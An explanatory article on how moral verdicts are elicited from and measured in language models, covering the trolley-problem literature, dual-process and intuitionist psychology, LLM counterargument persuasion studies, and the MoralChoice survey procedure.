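# Moral judgements and their revision in language models

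## What a moral verdict is, in a person and in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Users ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, or whether a particular lie was excusable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) puts the number of people who get personal moral advice this way in the millions. Researchers give the models invented dilemmas, many taken from philosophy, and look for a pattern in the answers.

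A verdict is the answer to a moral question about a case, such as which option is right, whether an act is permissible, or who is at fault. A person can reach the same verdict after a week's thought, on the spot, or to please whoever asked. Because the word covers only the answer and not how it was reached, it can apply to both people and language models before anyone has decided how alike they are.

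### The switch and the footbridge

The two cases that recur most often in this research come from a philosophical dispute about killing and letting die. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot assumed people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by this, even though it also trades one life for five.

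Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gives the choice to a bystander. In the switch case, the trolley's brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and five workmen are on the track ahead. The bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man. Only a great weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the bystander could shove the man over the railing to his death. Thomson had already introduced the footbridge case and coined the name "the trolley problem" in a 1976 paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020).

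Everybody Thomson asked said that Foot's driver may turn his trolley, and everybody she asked rejected the push. For the bystander at the switch she offered only her own view, that he may throw it, and she granted that some people feel more discomfort about him than about the driver. The psychologist Joshua Greene, in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*, reports that most people say yes to the switch. (The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls throwing the switch intuitively wrong, which fits the footbridge much better.)

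A consequentialist verdict favours the option with the best overall outcome, which in both cases means sacrificing one person to save five. A deontological verdict follows a rule, duty or right even when breaking it would bring a better outcome, so it opposes sacrificing the man on the bridge.

These labels describe verdicts, and inferring a person's moral theory from them is risky. Thomson gives the consequentialist verdict on the switch, but her argument for it rests on rights. She holds that killing someone infringes his right to life, and that saving five others is not by itself enough to justify it. The bystander may act because he redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and because he does so by moving a trolley, which in itself infringes nobody's rights. Shoving a man infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm. Someone who reasons this way will approve the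 switch and reject the push without inconsistency.

Thomson also thinks that the bystander *may* throw the switch but need not. With this same opinion, she would count as approving in a survey with the question "is it permissible?" and as disapproving in one with the question "must he do it?"

### Intuition and reasoning

Foot observed that people have strong intuitions about certain cases but find it hard to see the principles involved. An intuition here is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Reasoning is consciously working out a judgement from considerations and principles. The argument between Foot and Thomson shows how intuition and reasoning interact.

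Foot explained her cases by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help five. Thomson drew from this the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, and tested it on the bystander. If he does nothing, he lets five die but kills nobody, so the principle forbids him to touch the switch. Thomson's intuition was that he may touch it, and she gave up the principle. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on her later work, reports that many years later she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. By the argument of her own 1985 paper, that solution forbids the bystander to act, so this time she kept the principle over her intuition.

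Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: picking out the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Researchers disagree about how many of these abilities language models have. On MoReBench, a 2025 collection of dilemmas with marking schemes written by professional philosophers, the models' free-form answers covered only around 60 to 75% of what the schemes required. Zhu and Lazar replied that the philosophers and the models had been doing different tasks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write marking schemes too, and on 100 cases the models' schemes captured between 83.6 and 89.0% of the philosophers' content.

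That is decent evidence for the first two abilities. It is weaker evidence for weighing, because LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same exercise. It scored 86.2%, compared with 53.5% for its free-form answers. Scores on the exercise therefore probably depend more on listing considerations than on handling them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish having moral knowledge from organising it into a reasonable answer.

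### How a language model arrives at a verdict

Before any moral question reaches it, a model has gone through two broad phases of training, which van Duijn and colleagues describe in detail. Developers first collect an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its predictions, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, this first training maximises

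$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens taken into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula separates a wise moral remark from a vicious one. Developers filter out some hateful material beforehand, but whatever stays in the collection counts as something to predict. Given the switch case, a model fresh from this phase might continue with an answer, a joke, or a second dilemma.

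Fine-tuning is the further training that turns such a text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and values. It usually begins with examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Developers then train the model on preferences between answers. In the best-known method, people compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also have another language model compare the answers, and they can write principles for the assistant to follow, in a document often called a constitution.

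In mathematics and programming, developers can also use software to check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. No such software exists for the footbridge case, so a model's verdict on it depends on the text it learned from and on what raters and developers preferred.

By the time a user asks about the switch, the model's parameters no longer change. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and it means that the same question can get different answers, though someone who asks only once will not notice. Suppose a model asked for a one-word answer gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. On average, one user in five gets "no", and two users who type the same question get opposite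 verdicts 32% of the time. The probabilities also depend on the wording, and van Duijn and colleagues note that using certain words, or just reordering them, can influence the answer.

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. They sample the trace in the same way as any other text, and each sentence of it joins the text from which the model predicts what follows. A trace that opens with the lone workman's rights may therefore lead to a different verdict from one that opens with a count of the dead. An answer given without a trace is the closest thing a model has to an intuition, but only in the sense that no written steps come before it. The analogy implies nothing about feeling.

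### Calling the output a judgement

A person who says that the push is wrong has made a moral judgement in the ordinary sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises accounts of human moral judgement that include inference along with emotional evaluation, bodily experience, learning from other people and taking part in shared moral practices. Calling a model's output a judgement in this full sense assumes that the model has some counterpart to these. The paper concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it.

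Calling the output a verdict assumes much less. The text has to answer the question, and the model's answers have to be regular enough across many cases to be worth describing. This does not assume *moral competence*, the capacity to give the right answers because of the considerations that make them right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts that capacity with *moral performance*, the mere production of acceptable answers.

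Regularity can be tested without settling whether a model believes anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it for questions of fact in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results a model had to forecast. For each case, they gave every model 16 different requests, some for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds.

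They then supposed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, a degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. Under their main specification, the log-odds of a yes-or-no choice are a linear function of the log-odds of that number, so the choice becomes steadily more (or steadily less) likely as the number rises. If responses to the same case are largely unrelated, no such number will predict them. Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from a model's probability statements and used it to predict the decisions they had held back, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the true responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

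So "the model believes that this patient is ill" can be a useful summary of behaviour, whatever else it is. Two details of the study also apply to moral research. Smolin and Wilder treat any single response as a noisy measurement of the hidden number, not as the belief itself, which is sensible because responses are sampled. They also found that the number shifts as a model writes out its reasoning, so verdicts given before and after the reasoning may need separate study.

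It is uncertain whether their main result carries over. A patient either has kidney disease or does not, and the hidden number is a degree of belief about that. A model's answers about the footbridge might reflect one stable leaning, or several that differ when the question changes from "is it permissible?" to "would you do it?"

### Description, reliability and revision

Suppose a model approves of the switch in nine samples out of ten, and most people approve as well. This shows that the model and most people agree, but not that either is right. Ethics has long distinguished descriptive work, which studies what people judge to be right, from prescriptive work, which asks what they should do. Builders of models have blurred this distinction before. Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, was criticised partly because, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, it was presented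 as a future source of moral judgement when its data represented the opinions of mostly educated American crowd workers.

Now suppose the share falls from nine in ten to five in ten when the question lists the two options in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect whether the workman may be killed, so some of those verdicts cannot have depended on the merits of the case. This is evidence against the verdicts' reliability, but it doesn't show which answer is correct, and it wouldn't even if the philosophers had agreed on one.

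Someone who learns that a verdict is unreliable can drop it, keep it with less confidence, or look for a principle that would support it. Thomson's two responses to Foot show that a careful philosopher can reject a principle because of a verdict about a case at one time, and reject such a verdict because of a principle at another. For a model, there is also the question of who does the revising, since a user can argue with it in conversation and a developer can retrain it.

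### Why psychology comes into it

Psychologists were collecting moral verdicts from people long before language models existed, and researchers reused existing material to test the models. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated survey, lists studies that gave models the Defining Issues Test, which is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning matures in stages, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about broad moral values. Other studies used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers also gave models hundreds of variants of the trolley cases. Using the same questions lets researchers compare a model's answers with people's.

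A model's good score on a test designed for humans does not establish that the model has the capacity being tested, a point van Duijn and colleagues make about research on model behaviour generally. They also warn that training text may contain the test questions. This is almost certain for the trolley problem because people have written so much about it, and a model may be repeating a familiar discussion where a person new to the case would have to think.

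According to Greene's dual-process theory, deontological verdicts come mainly from automatic emotional responses and consequentialist ones from controlled reasoning. Researchers can easily test whether a language model gives consequentialist answers more often with a reasoning trace than without one. The result is harder to interpret, because Greene's theory is about emotion and deliberation competing in a human brain, whereas a model produces both its immediate and its reasoned answers by the same token-by-token sampling.

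## How intuition and reasoning shape people's moral judgements

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists who studied moral judgement mostly studied reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and then examined how they justified their answers. He thought that people made such decisions by reasoning, though feelings could contribute. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes how later researchers came to doubt this, partly because people often could not give a rational basis for their strong moral convictions. Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene developed the two best-known alternatives. Both think that intuition produces many moral judgements, but they disagree about how large a role reasoning plays.

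### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that quick intuitions cause moral judgements and that reasoning, when people do it at all, usually comes afterwards. By his definition, an intuition includes a feeling of good or bad, but he counts both intuition and reasoning as cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

His model has six links. Suppose Beth tells her friend Anna that Robert has mistreated her.

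1. Anna feels at once that Robert behaved badly (the intuitive judgement link).
2. When someone asks her why, she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has (post hoc reasoning).
3. She puts these arguments to other people. If they work, Haidt thinks, it is because they set off a new intuition in the listener, and their logic matters much less (reasoned persuasion).
4. The mere fact that Beth condemns Robert pushes Anna towards condemning him too, without any argument (social persuasion).
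5. Occasionally, Anna reasons her way to a verdict that goes against her own intuition (reasoned judgement).
6. Or she imagines the quarrel from Robert's side, and a second intuition arises to compete with the first (private reflection).

Haidt expects the last two links to operate less often than the others. Reasoned judgement should occur mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. A strong intuition tends to persist even when the person states a different judgement. Most revision therefore comes from other people. Someone thinking alone is more like a lawyer building a case for a client than a judge looking for the truth.

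In a 1993 study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, Americans and Brazilians judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that the acts hurt nobody but still usually called them wrong. Their answers about how much watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. Haidt also points out that a correlation between a verdict and a reason doesn't show which came first. For example, people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but they may have come to believe this because they already opposed abortion.

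Much of the remaining evidence is about first impressions, attitudes and persuasion in general, so Haidt presented his model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt opens his paper with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to repeat it, and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say the siblings did wrong. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many eventually say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) coined the term "moral dumbfounding" for stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without having reasons for it.

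In the original interviews, an experimenter played devil's advocate and answered each objection with details from the story. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that approval of what the siblings did rose from 20% of participants at the start to 32% by the end. The other 68% still condemned it.

Royzman and colleagues doubted that these people had no reasons for their judgement, because a reader may not believe that the siblings' affair will do no damage. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, about 25 for their relationship not suffering, and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

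They then interviewed 28 other students much as in the original study. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, 19 of these heard the counterargument, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they did not believe that the siblings and those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would follow. Some had also begun with reasons that the counterargument doesn't address, such as the harm the siblings risked, since risking harm can be wrong even if none occurs, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

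A third study with stricter criteria found a dumbfounding rate of about zero. All three studies used small samples of students, and their interviews offered participants a list of reasons, which the original study had not done. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) did find some dumbfounding. In its last two studies, 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reasons, or 32% and 24% counting those who simply declared the act wrong. It also notes that the original study had not been published in peer-reviewed form and that nobody had directly replicated it.

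Some people probably keep their verdict after running out of reasons. But 68% is a poor estimate of how many, because it includes everyone the experimenter failed to persuade, including any who had good reasons to remain unpersuaded.

### Greene's dual-process theory and its evidence

Greene gives private reasoning a larger role than Haidt does. In his account of the footbridge case, the thought of pushing the man triggers a strong automatic aversion, and most people follow that reaction. A minority override it by deliberately weighing harms and benefits, and approve the push. The switch case provokes less aversion, so most people decide by the number of lives at stake. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quote Paxton and Greene as saying that reasoned judgement within one person is rare in Haidt's model but can be a ubiquitous part of moral common sense in Greene's.

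In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) points out that the dual-process theory makes two separate claims. The first links deontological judgements to automatic processing, and the second links consequentialist judgements (which psychologists usually call "utilitarian") to slower, effortful controlled processing. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the second, and Kahane thinks most of the evidence concerns the first.

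Greene and colleagues published the founding brain-imaging study in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas inside a scanner. Some were "personal", like the footbridge case, where one person harms another up close, and others were "impersonal", like the switch case. People showed more activity in brain areas implicated in emotion when judging personal dilemmas, and more in areas implicated in controlled thought, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, when judging impersonal ones. They also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, which suggested that they needed time to overcome their aversion to it.

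The samples were tiny, and the difference in response times did not hold up once researchers used better-controlled dilemmas. The main comparison was between two kinds of dilemma, so it provides little evidence about what happens in the few people who approve the push. In a 2004 follow-up that compared verdicts within difficult personal dilemmas, consequentialist verdicts were associated with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in an area linked to conflict.

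Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who tend to lose social emotions, approve of personal harms more often than healthy people do. This is consistent with the idea that emotion is what usually leads people to reject such harms. But Kahane argues that it fits poorly with the claim that consequentialist judgements come from deliberate reasoning, because these patients reach them faster than healthy people do.

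**Cognitive load.** Brain activity that accompanies a verdict may not have caused it, so in 2008 Greene and colleagues had people judge dilemmas while searching a stream of digits for a target. If only consequentialist verdicts depend on controlled processing, the extra task should disrupt only those. It slowed consequentialist verdicts but not deontological ones. However, people gave consequentialist verdicts just as often with the extra task as without it, although the theory predicts fewer. These verdicts seem to involve effort, but the experiment did not show that they depend on it.

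Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) varied how many people a killing would save and made some participants answer quickly. Hurried participants gave fewer consequentialist verdicts when the killing saved relatively few people. When it saved the most, they gave as many as those who weren't hurried, according to a passage quoted in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.03). If favouring the better outcome always took time, haste should have reduced these verdicts at every ratio, so the consequentialist verdict apparently becomes easy when a killing saves enough lives.

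People with more working memory, and people who enjoy effortful thinking, give somewhat more consequentialist verdicts in these moral dilemmas. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to induce reflection with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The best-known one asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. People who did the puzzles before the dilemmas gave more consequentialist verdicts.

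Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, objects that in the dilemmas behind the working-memory and puzzle results, the victim will die whatever the participant does. For example, in a dilemma from a 2007 study of brain damage, terrorists are going to kill a group of hostages, but one terrorist offers to let the participant and eight children escape if the participant kills a particular fellow hostage. Many deontological views permit killing in such a case, so approving of it may have little to do with favouring consequences over rules.

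### Kahane's objection: content and process

Pushing the man is a consequentialist choice that most people find counterintuitive, while refusing to push is deontological and intuitive. A study that compares only these two verdicts cannot show whether its results are due to the content of the verdicts or to how intuitive they are. Kahane added cases in which the consequentialist choice is the intuitive one, such as lying to prevent serious harm.

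| | Intuitive for most people | Counterintuitive for most people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Lie to prevent harm | Push the man |
| Deontological | Refuse to push | Refuse to lie |

If Greene is right, deciding to push and deciding to lie should involve similar processes, because both verdicts are consequentialist. If the processes depend instead on how intuitive a verdict is, deciding to push should resemble deciding not to lie.

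Kahane and his colleagues tested this in a study published in 2012. They first asked 18 people for their immediate verdicts and classed a verdict as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. A separate group then judged both kinds of dilemma while their brains were scanned. Differences in brain activity depended almost entirely on whether a verdict was intuitive, and very little on its content. Approving the push and refusing to lie produced very similar patterns, although the first breaks a rule to get a better outcome and the second follows a rule despite a worse one.

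The same study gives only partial support to Kahane's own view that counterintuitive verdicts generally involve controlled processing. Participants found these verdicts more difficult, but took no longer to reach them and showed no extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They did show extra activity in an area that other studies had linked to emotional conflict and guilt. Greene replied in correspondence that he had meant his theory as essentially this general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive verdicts. Kahane answered that nobody had presented or understood it that way, and that such a claim could not support the case for utilitarianism that Greene builds on the theory.

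Kahane also suggests that people who approve of the push weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm, and decide that the first is stronger in this case. They can hardly be deliberating about the arithmetic, since everyone can see that five is more than one. Most of them also say that pushing is permissible rather than required, whereas a strict utilitarian would have to say it is required. Weighing duties is a familiar deontological way of thinking, even though it leads to a consequentialist verdict here. On this account, people who approve need fewer lives at stake than others do before they will set aside the duty not to harm.

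Even if every consequentialist verdict came from deliberation, most people who deliberate might still reach other verdicts. Suppose 100 people judge the footbridge case. Eighty answer from intuition and reject the push. The other 20 deliberate, and 14 of them reject it while six approve. All the approvals came from deliberation, yet 70% of those who deliberated still rejected the push, as their intuition had initially led them to do.

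Some people may approve of the push because they feel little aversion to it. In *Cold or calculating?*, a 2013 brain-imaging study, people who gave more counterintuitive consequentialist verdicts tended to enjoy effortful thought more, but also to score higher on psychoticism, a trait that includes low empathic concern. Of these two traits, only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in a brain area implicated in empathy and guilt. Two people can therefore give the same verdict even though one had to overcome a reluctance that the other never felt.

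### Consequentialist intuitions

In the four studies of *The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019), people first answered a moral dilemma under time pressure while a second task occupied their attention, and then answered it again with as much time as they liked. In more than 70% of the cases where the final verdict was consequentialist, the first one had been too. If people reached consequentialist verdicts by correcting a deontological intuition, most of those first verdicts should have been deontological.

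In the remaining cases people switched after thinking, so correction does happen, but it is not usual. Bago and De Neys concluded that a dilemma can trigger a consequentialist and a deontological intuition at the same time, and that the verdict depends on how strong each is. A defender of the older theory could reply that people may deliberate a little even when giving a hurried first answer. The deadline and the second task make that less likely but cannot rule it out.

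### The CNI model

Researchers in all of these studies had to decide how to classify a refusal to push. Someone who refuses may be following a rule against killing, may care little about the number of deaths, or may dislike intervening in anything. Gawronski and colleagues built the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. *C* is sensitivity to consequences, *N* is sensitivity to moral norms, and *I* is a general preference for inaction. They argue, in a line quoted in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, that researchers cannot classify a judgement as consequentialist without confirming that it is sensitive to consequences.

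The model treats each answer as the result of up to three chance steps. With probability *C*, the person chooses whatever has the better outcome. Otherwise, with probability *N*, the person does what the norm says. If neither consequences nor the norm settles the matter, the person stays inactive with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. In the ordinary footbridge case the outcome favours acting and the norm forbids it, so

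$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

One such case cannot determine three unknown numbers, so the researchers use four versions of each dilemma. The norm either forbids or requires the action, and the action makes the outcome either better or worse. Adapted versions of the footbridge dilemma can show how this works for two imaginary groups. Group A has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5, while Group B has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.75.

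| Version | Outcome favours | Norm favours | A acts | B acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man to save five people | acting | not acting | 40% | 40% |
| Push the man to save an empty shed | not acting | not acting | 20% | 20% |
| Stop someone else who is about to push him to save a shed | acting | acting | 80% | 40% |
| Stop someone else who is about to push him to save five people | not acting | acting | 60% | 20% |

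In the first version, which is the only one a traditional study would use, both groups refuse in 60% of cases and look equally deontological. The last two versions separate them. Group A often intervenes to protect the man, whereas Group B ignores the norm and is just reluctant to act. The numbers can be calculated from the answers. *C* is the first rate minus the second, and (1 − *C*)*N* is the fourth minus the second. For Group A, (1 − *C*)*N* is 0.4, and dividing by 1 − *C*, which is 0.8, gives *N* = 0.5.

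The distinction affects how to interpret the results on cognitive load and time pressure. People who approve fewer killings under these conditions may be more reluctant to take any action at all. Gawronski and colleagues found that cognitive load mainly increased the preference for inaction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that load specifically disables reasoning about consequences.

### What is left of dual-process theory

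A modest version of the theory holds up well. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* reduces the theory to the claim that people have at least two processes for making ethical judgements, that different conditions affect each one, and that one is faster and requires less attention and working memory. Neither Kahane's results nor those of Bago and De Neys contradict that claim. There is also decent evidence that an automatic aversion underlies many refusals to push. Kahane largely accepts that such refusals rest on intuition, though he thinks the role of emotion is less certain.

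The claim that consequentialist verdicts come mainly from reasoning has held up much less well. It generalised from trolley-like cases, and even in those cases people often reach consequentialist verdicts immediately. Two weaker claims still hold. Going against a strong intuition tends to be harder than following it, whichever kind of verdict results, and reflective people are somewhat more consequentialist in the dilemmas researchers have used.

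### What makes people change a verdict

None of this settles how people revise a verdict, since they may do so through a different process from the one that produced it. Haidt's model implies that an argument will rarely work by its logic alone. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in a second experiment in their 2012 paper, using the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and some had extra time to think before they answered. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had the extra time. So reasons can influence even a verdict that Haidt used as his leading example of intuition, if people take time to consider them.

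A case can also change someone's mind about a principle, as Thomson's bystander case once did for her. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the action that would save the most lives. The participants otherwise strongly endorsed a principle in favour of saving the most lives, but they endorsed it less after judging the dilemma, and the change was still there several hours later. This is a real change of moral opinion, but it does not show that people will give up a strong intuition, because the participants kept their verdict and revised the principle.

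Stanley and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether reasons change people's moral verdicts. People chose between two options in a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. They were more likely to change their minds after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. Most people kept their first choice whatever they had read, and that choice predicted their final one far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more highly. These results largely fit Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer.

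A more recent experiment found that changes of mind were fairly common. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Each participant judged the switch and footbridge cases on a six-point scale. The experimenter then played a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument, and the participant read it aloud and judged the case again. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, had generated the counterarguments in autumn 2024. Each gave arguments from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals.

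At first, 65% of participants approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case. After reading a counterargument, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. Tamura and colleagues had predicted more reversals in the switch case, because they expected the more emotional judgements in the footbridge case to resist argument, but they found no significant difference. One explanation they offer, drawing on Bago and De Neys, is that if people already have intuitions both for and against the sacrifice, a counterargument may only need to strengthen the weaker one.

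The size of the effect is uncertain. Every participant saw a counterargument, so there is no control group for estimating how many would have crossed the midpoint just from being asked again. No one received a counterargument from a person, so the study did not test whether a language model persuades better than a human would. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before presenting the case against it, which may have suggested that a change was welcome.

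Older participants reversed their verdicts more often than younger ones in both the switch case (39% vs 23%) and the footbridge case (41% vs 32%), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Unfamiliarity with language models may explain part of any difference, since 12% of older participants had used one before, compared with 84% of younger participants. Among older adults in the footbridge case, those who reversed had lower scores on nine of ten cognitive tests. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of language models predicted who would reverse. In both dilemmas, people who had found the case difficult were more likely to reverse. In the switch case, people who had felt less confident in their first verdict were also more likely to do so.

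## How a model's verdict is elicited and measured

Tamura and colleagues could not tell how many of their participants would have changed sides just because someone asked them again. This is hard to measure in people because they remember their first answer. A language model has no access to earlier sessions unless the software includes their text in the prompt, so a researcher can ask it the same question sixty times without earlier answers influencing later ones.

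Because models sample their replies, a single "no" to the footbridge case does not show whether a model would answer "no" 99% or 51% of the time. A different wording might also have produced a "yes". *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, warns that results on moral tests do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

### Scoring agreement with people

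Earlier work mostly measured how often a model's answer matched the one people gave. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that tests commonsense morality this way. Delphi's developers took the same approach but also used crowd workers' labels to train the model.

Agreement with human labels is easy to compute. It is a sensible measure where nearly everyone agrees, but not where people are evenly split, because then no label is worth matching. The score also depends on who wrote the labels. *Right vs. Right* (2024) reports that Fraser and colleagues probed Delphi in 2022 and found that it generally reflects the moral principles of the groups who did the labelling. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) describes these principles as liberal and Western, with autonomy ranked above community and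 divinity. Finally, a match on one wording does not show that the model would also match on another.

### The MoralChoice procedure

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) treated models as survey respondents in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, averages over different ways of asking each question. Each scenario offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule of common morality such as "do not kill". The better action is obvious in 687 scenarios, such as one in which a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run into them. The survey also has 680 scenarios in which the better action is not obvious, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Language models drafted most of the scenarios, and the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent ones by hand. Three annotators also checked each of the clear cases.

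The procedure for one scenario has five steps.

1. Write the question in three forms. One labels the actions A and B and asks for a letter. Another asks the model to repeat the action it would choose, word for word. The last asks whether it would prefer one action over the other, yes or no.
2. Put the two actions in both orders, which makes six versions.
3. Ask each version several times, in a new session each time. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten samples per version for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones.
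4. Turn each reply into a choice. A set of rules counts "A" and "I would choose option A" as the same answer.
5. Average the results.

The outcome is the marginal action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses a given action, averaged over equivalent wordings, option orders and repeated samples. If *m<sub>z</sub>* is the number of samples, out of *M*, in which the model chooses action *a* under version *z*, the estimate for scenario *x* is

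$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\frac{m_z}{M}$$

The researchers chose to give all six versions equal weight by dividing by six. Scherrer and colleagues point out that other weights can lead to other conclusions, and that nobody knows how often real users phrase a question in each way. All three question forms are about what the model would do or prefer, so the result measures chosen actions. A model could consistently decline to do something it would call permissible.

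Some models refused to answer a small number of scenarios, so the researchers added an instruction not to refuse. They discarded any remaining invalid replies and entered 0.5 if a version produced no valid reply. That value doesn't distinguish a model that declines to choose from one that is evenly split between the options.

An average can also hide how it came about. Imagine one model that chooses at random and another that always picks whichever action comes first, a possibility that Shi and Scherrer (2024) mention in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, their plain-language summary of the study. For the action of helping the mother to die, with ten samples per version, they would look like this:

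| | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second | Marginal action likelihood | Consistency | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are the measures that separate these models. Average uncertainty is the entropy of the answers within each version, averaged over the six versions. Entropy is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. Consistency is

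$$1 - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}\right)$$

where *p<sub>z</sub>* is the distribution of answers under version *z*, *p̄* is the average distribution over all six, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another. Reversing the order also cancels any general leaning towards "yes" or "no" in the yes-or-no form, a bias that a later section examines.

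Scherrer and colleagues gave the survey to 28 models. Most chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were close to undecided in the ambiguous ones. Three small OpenAI models looked undecided even in clear scenarios, mainly because their answers changed with the option order and the question form. Shi and Scherrer also describe a clear scenario in which 11 of the 28 models preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game, perhaps because people often do this in the text the models learned from.

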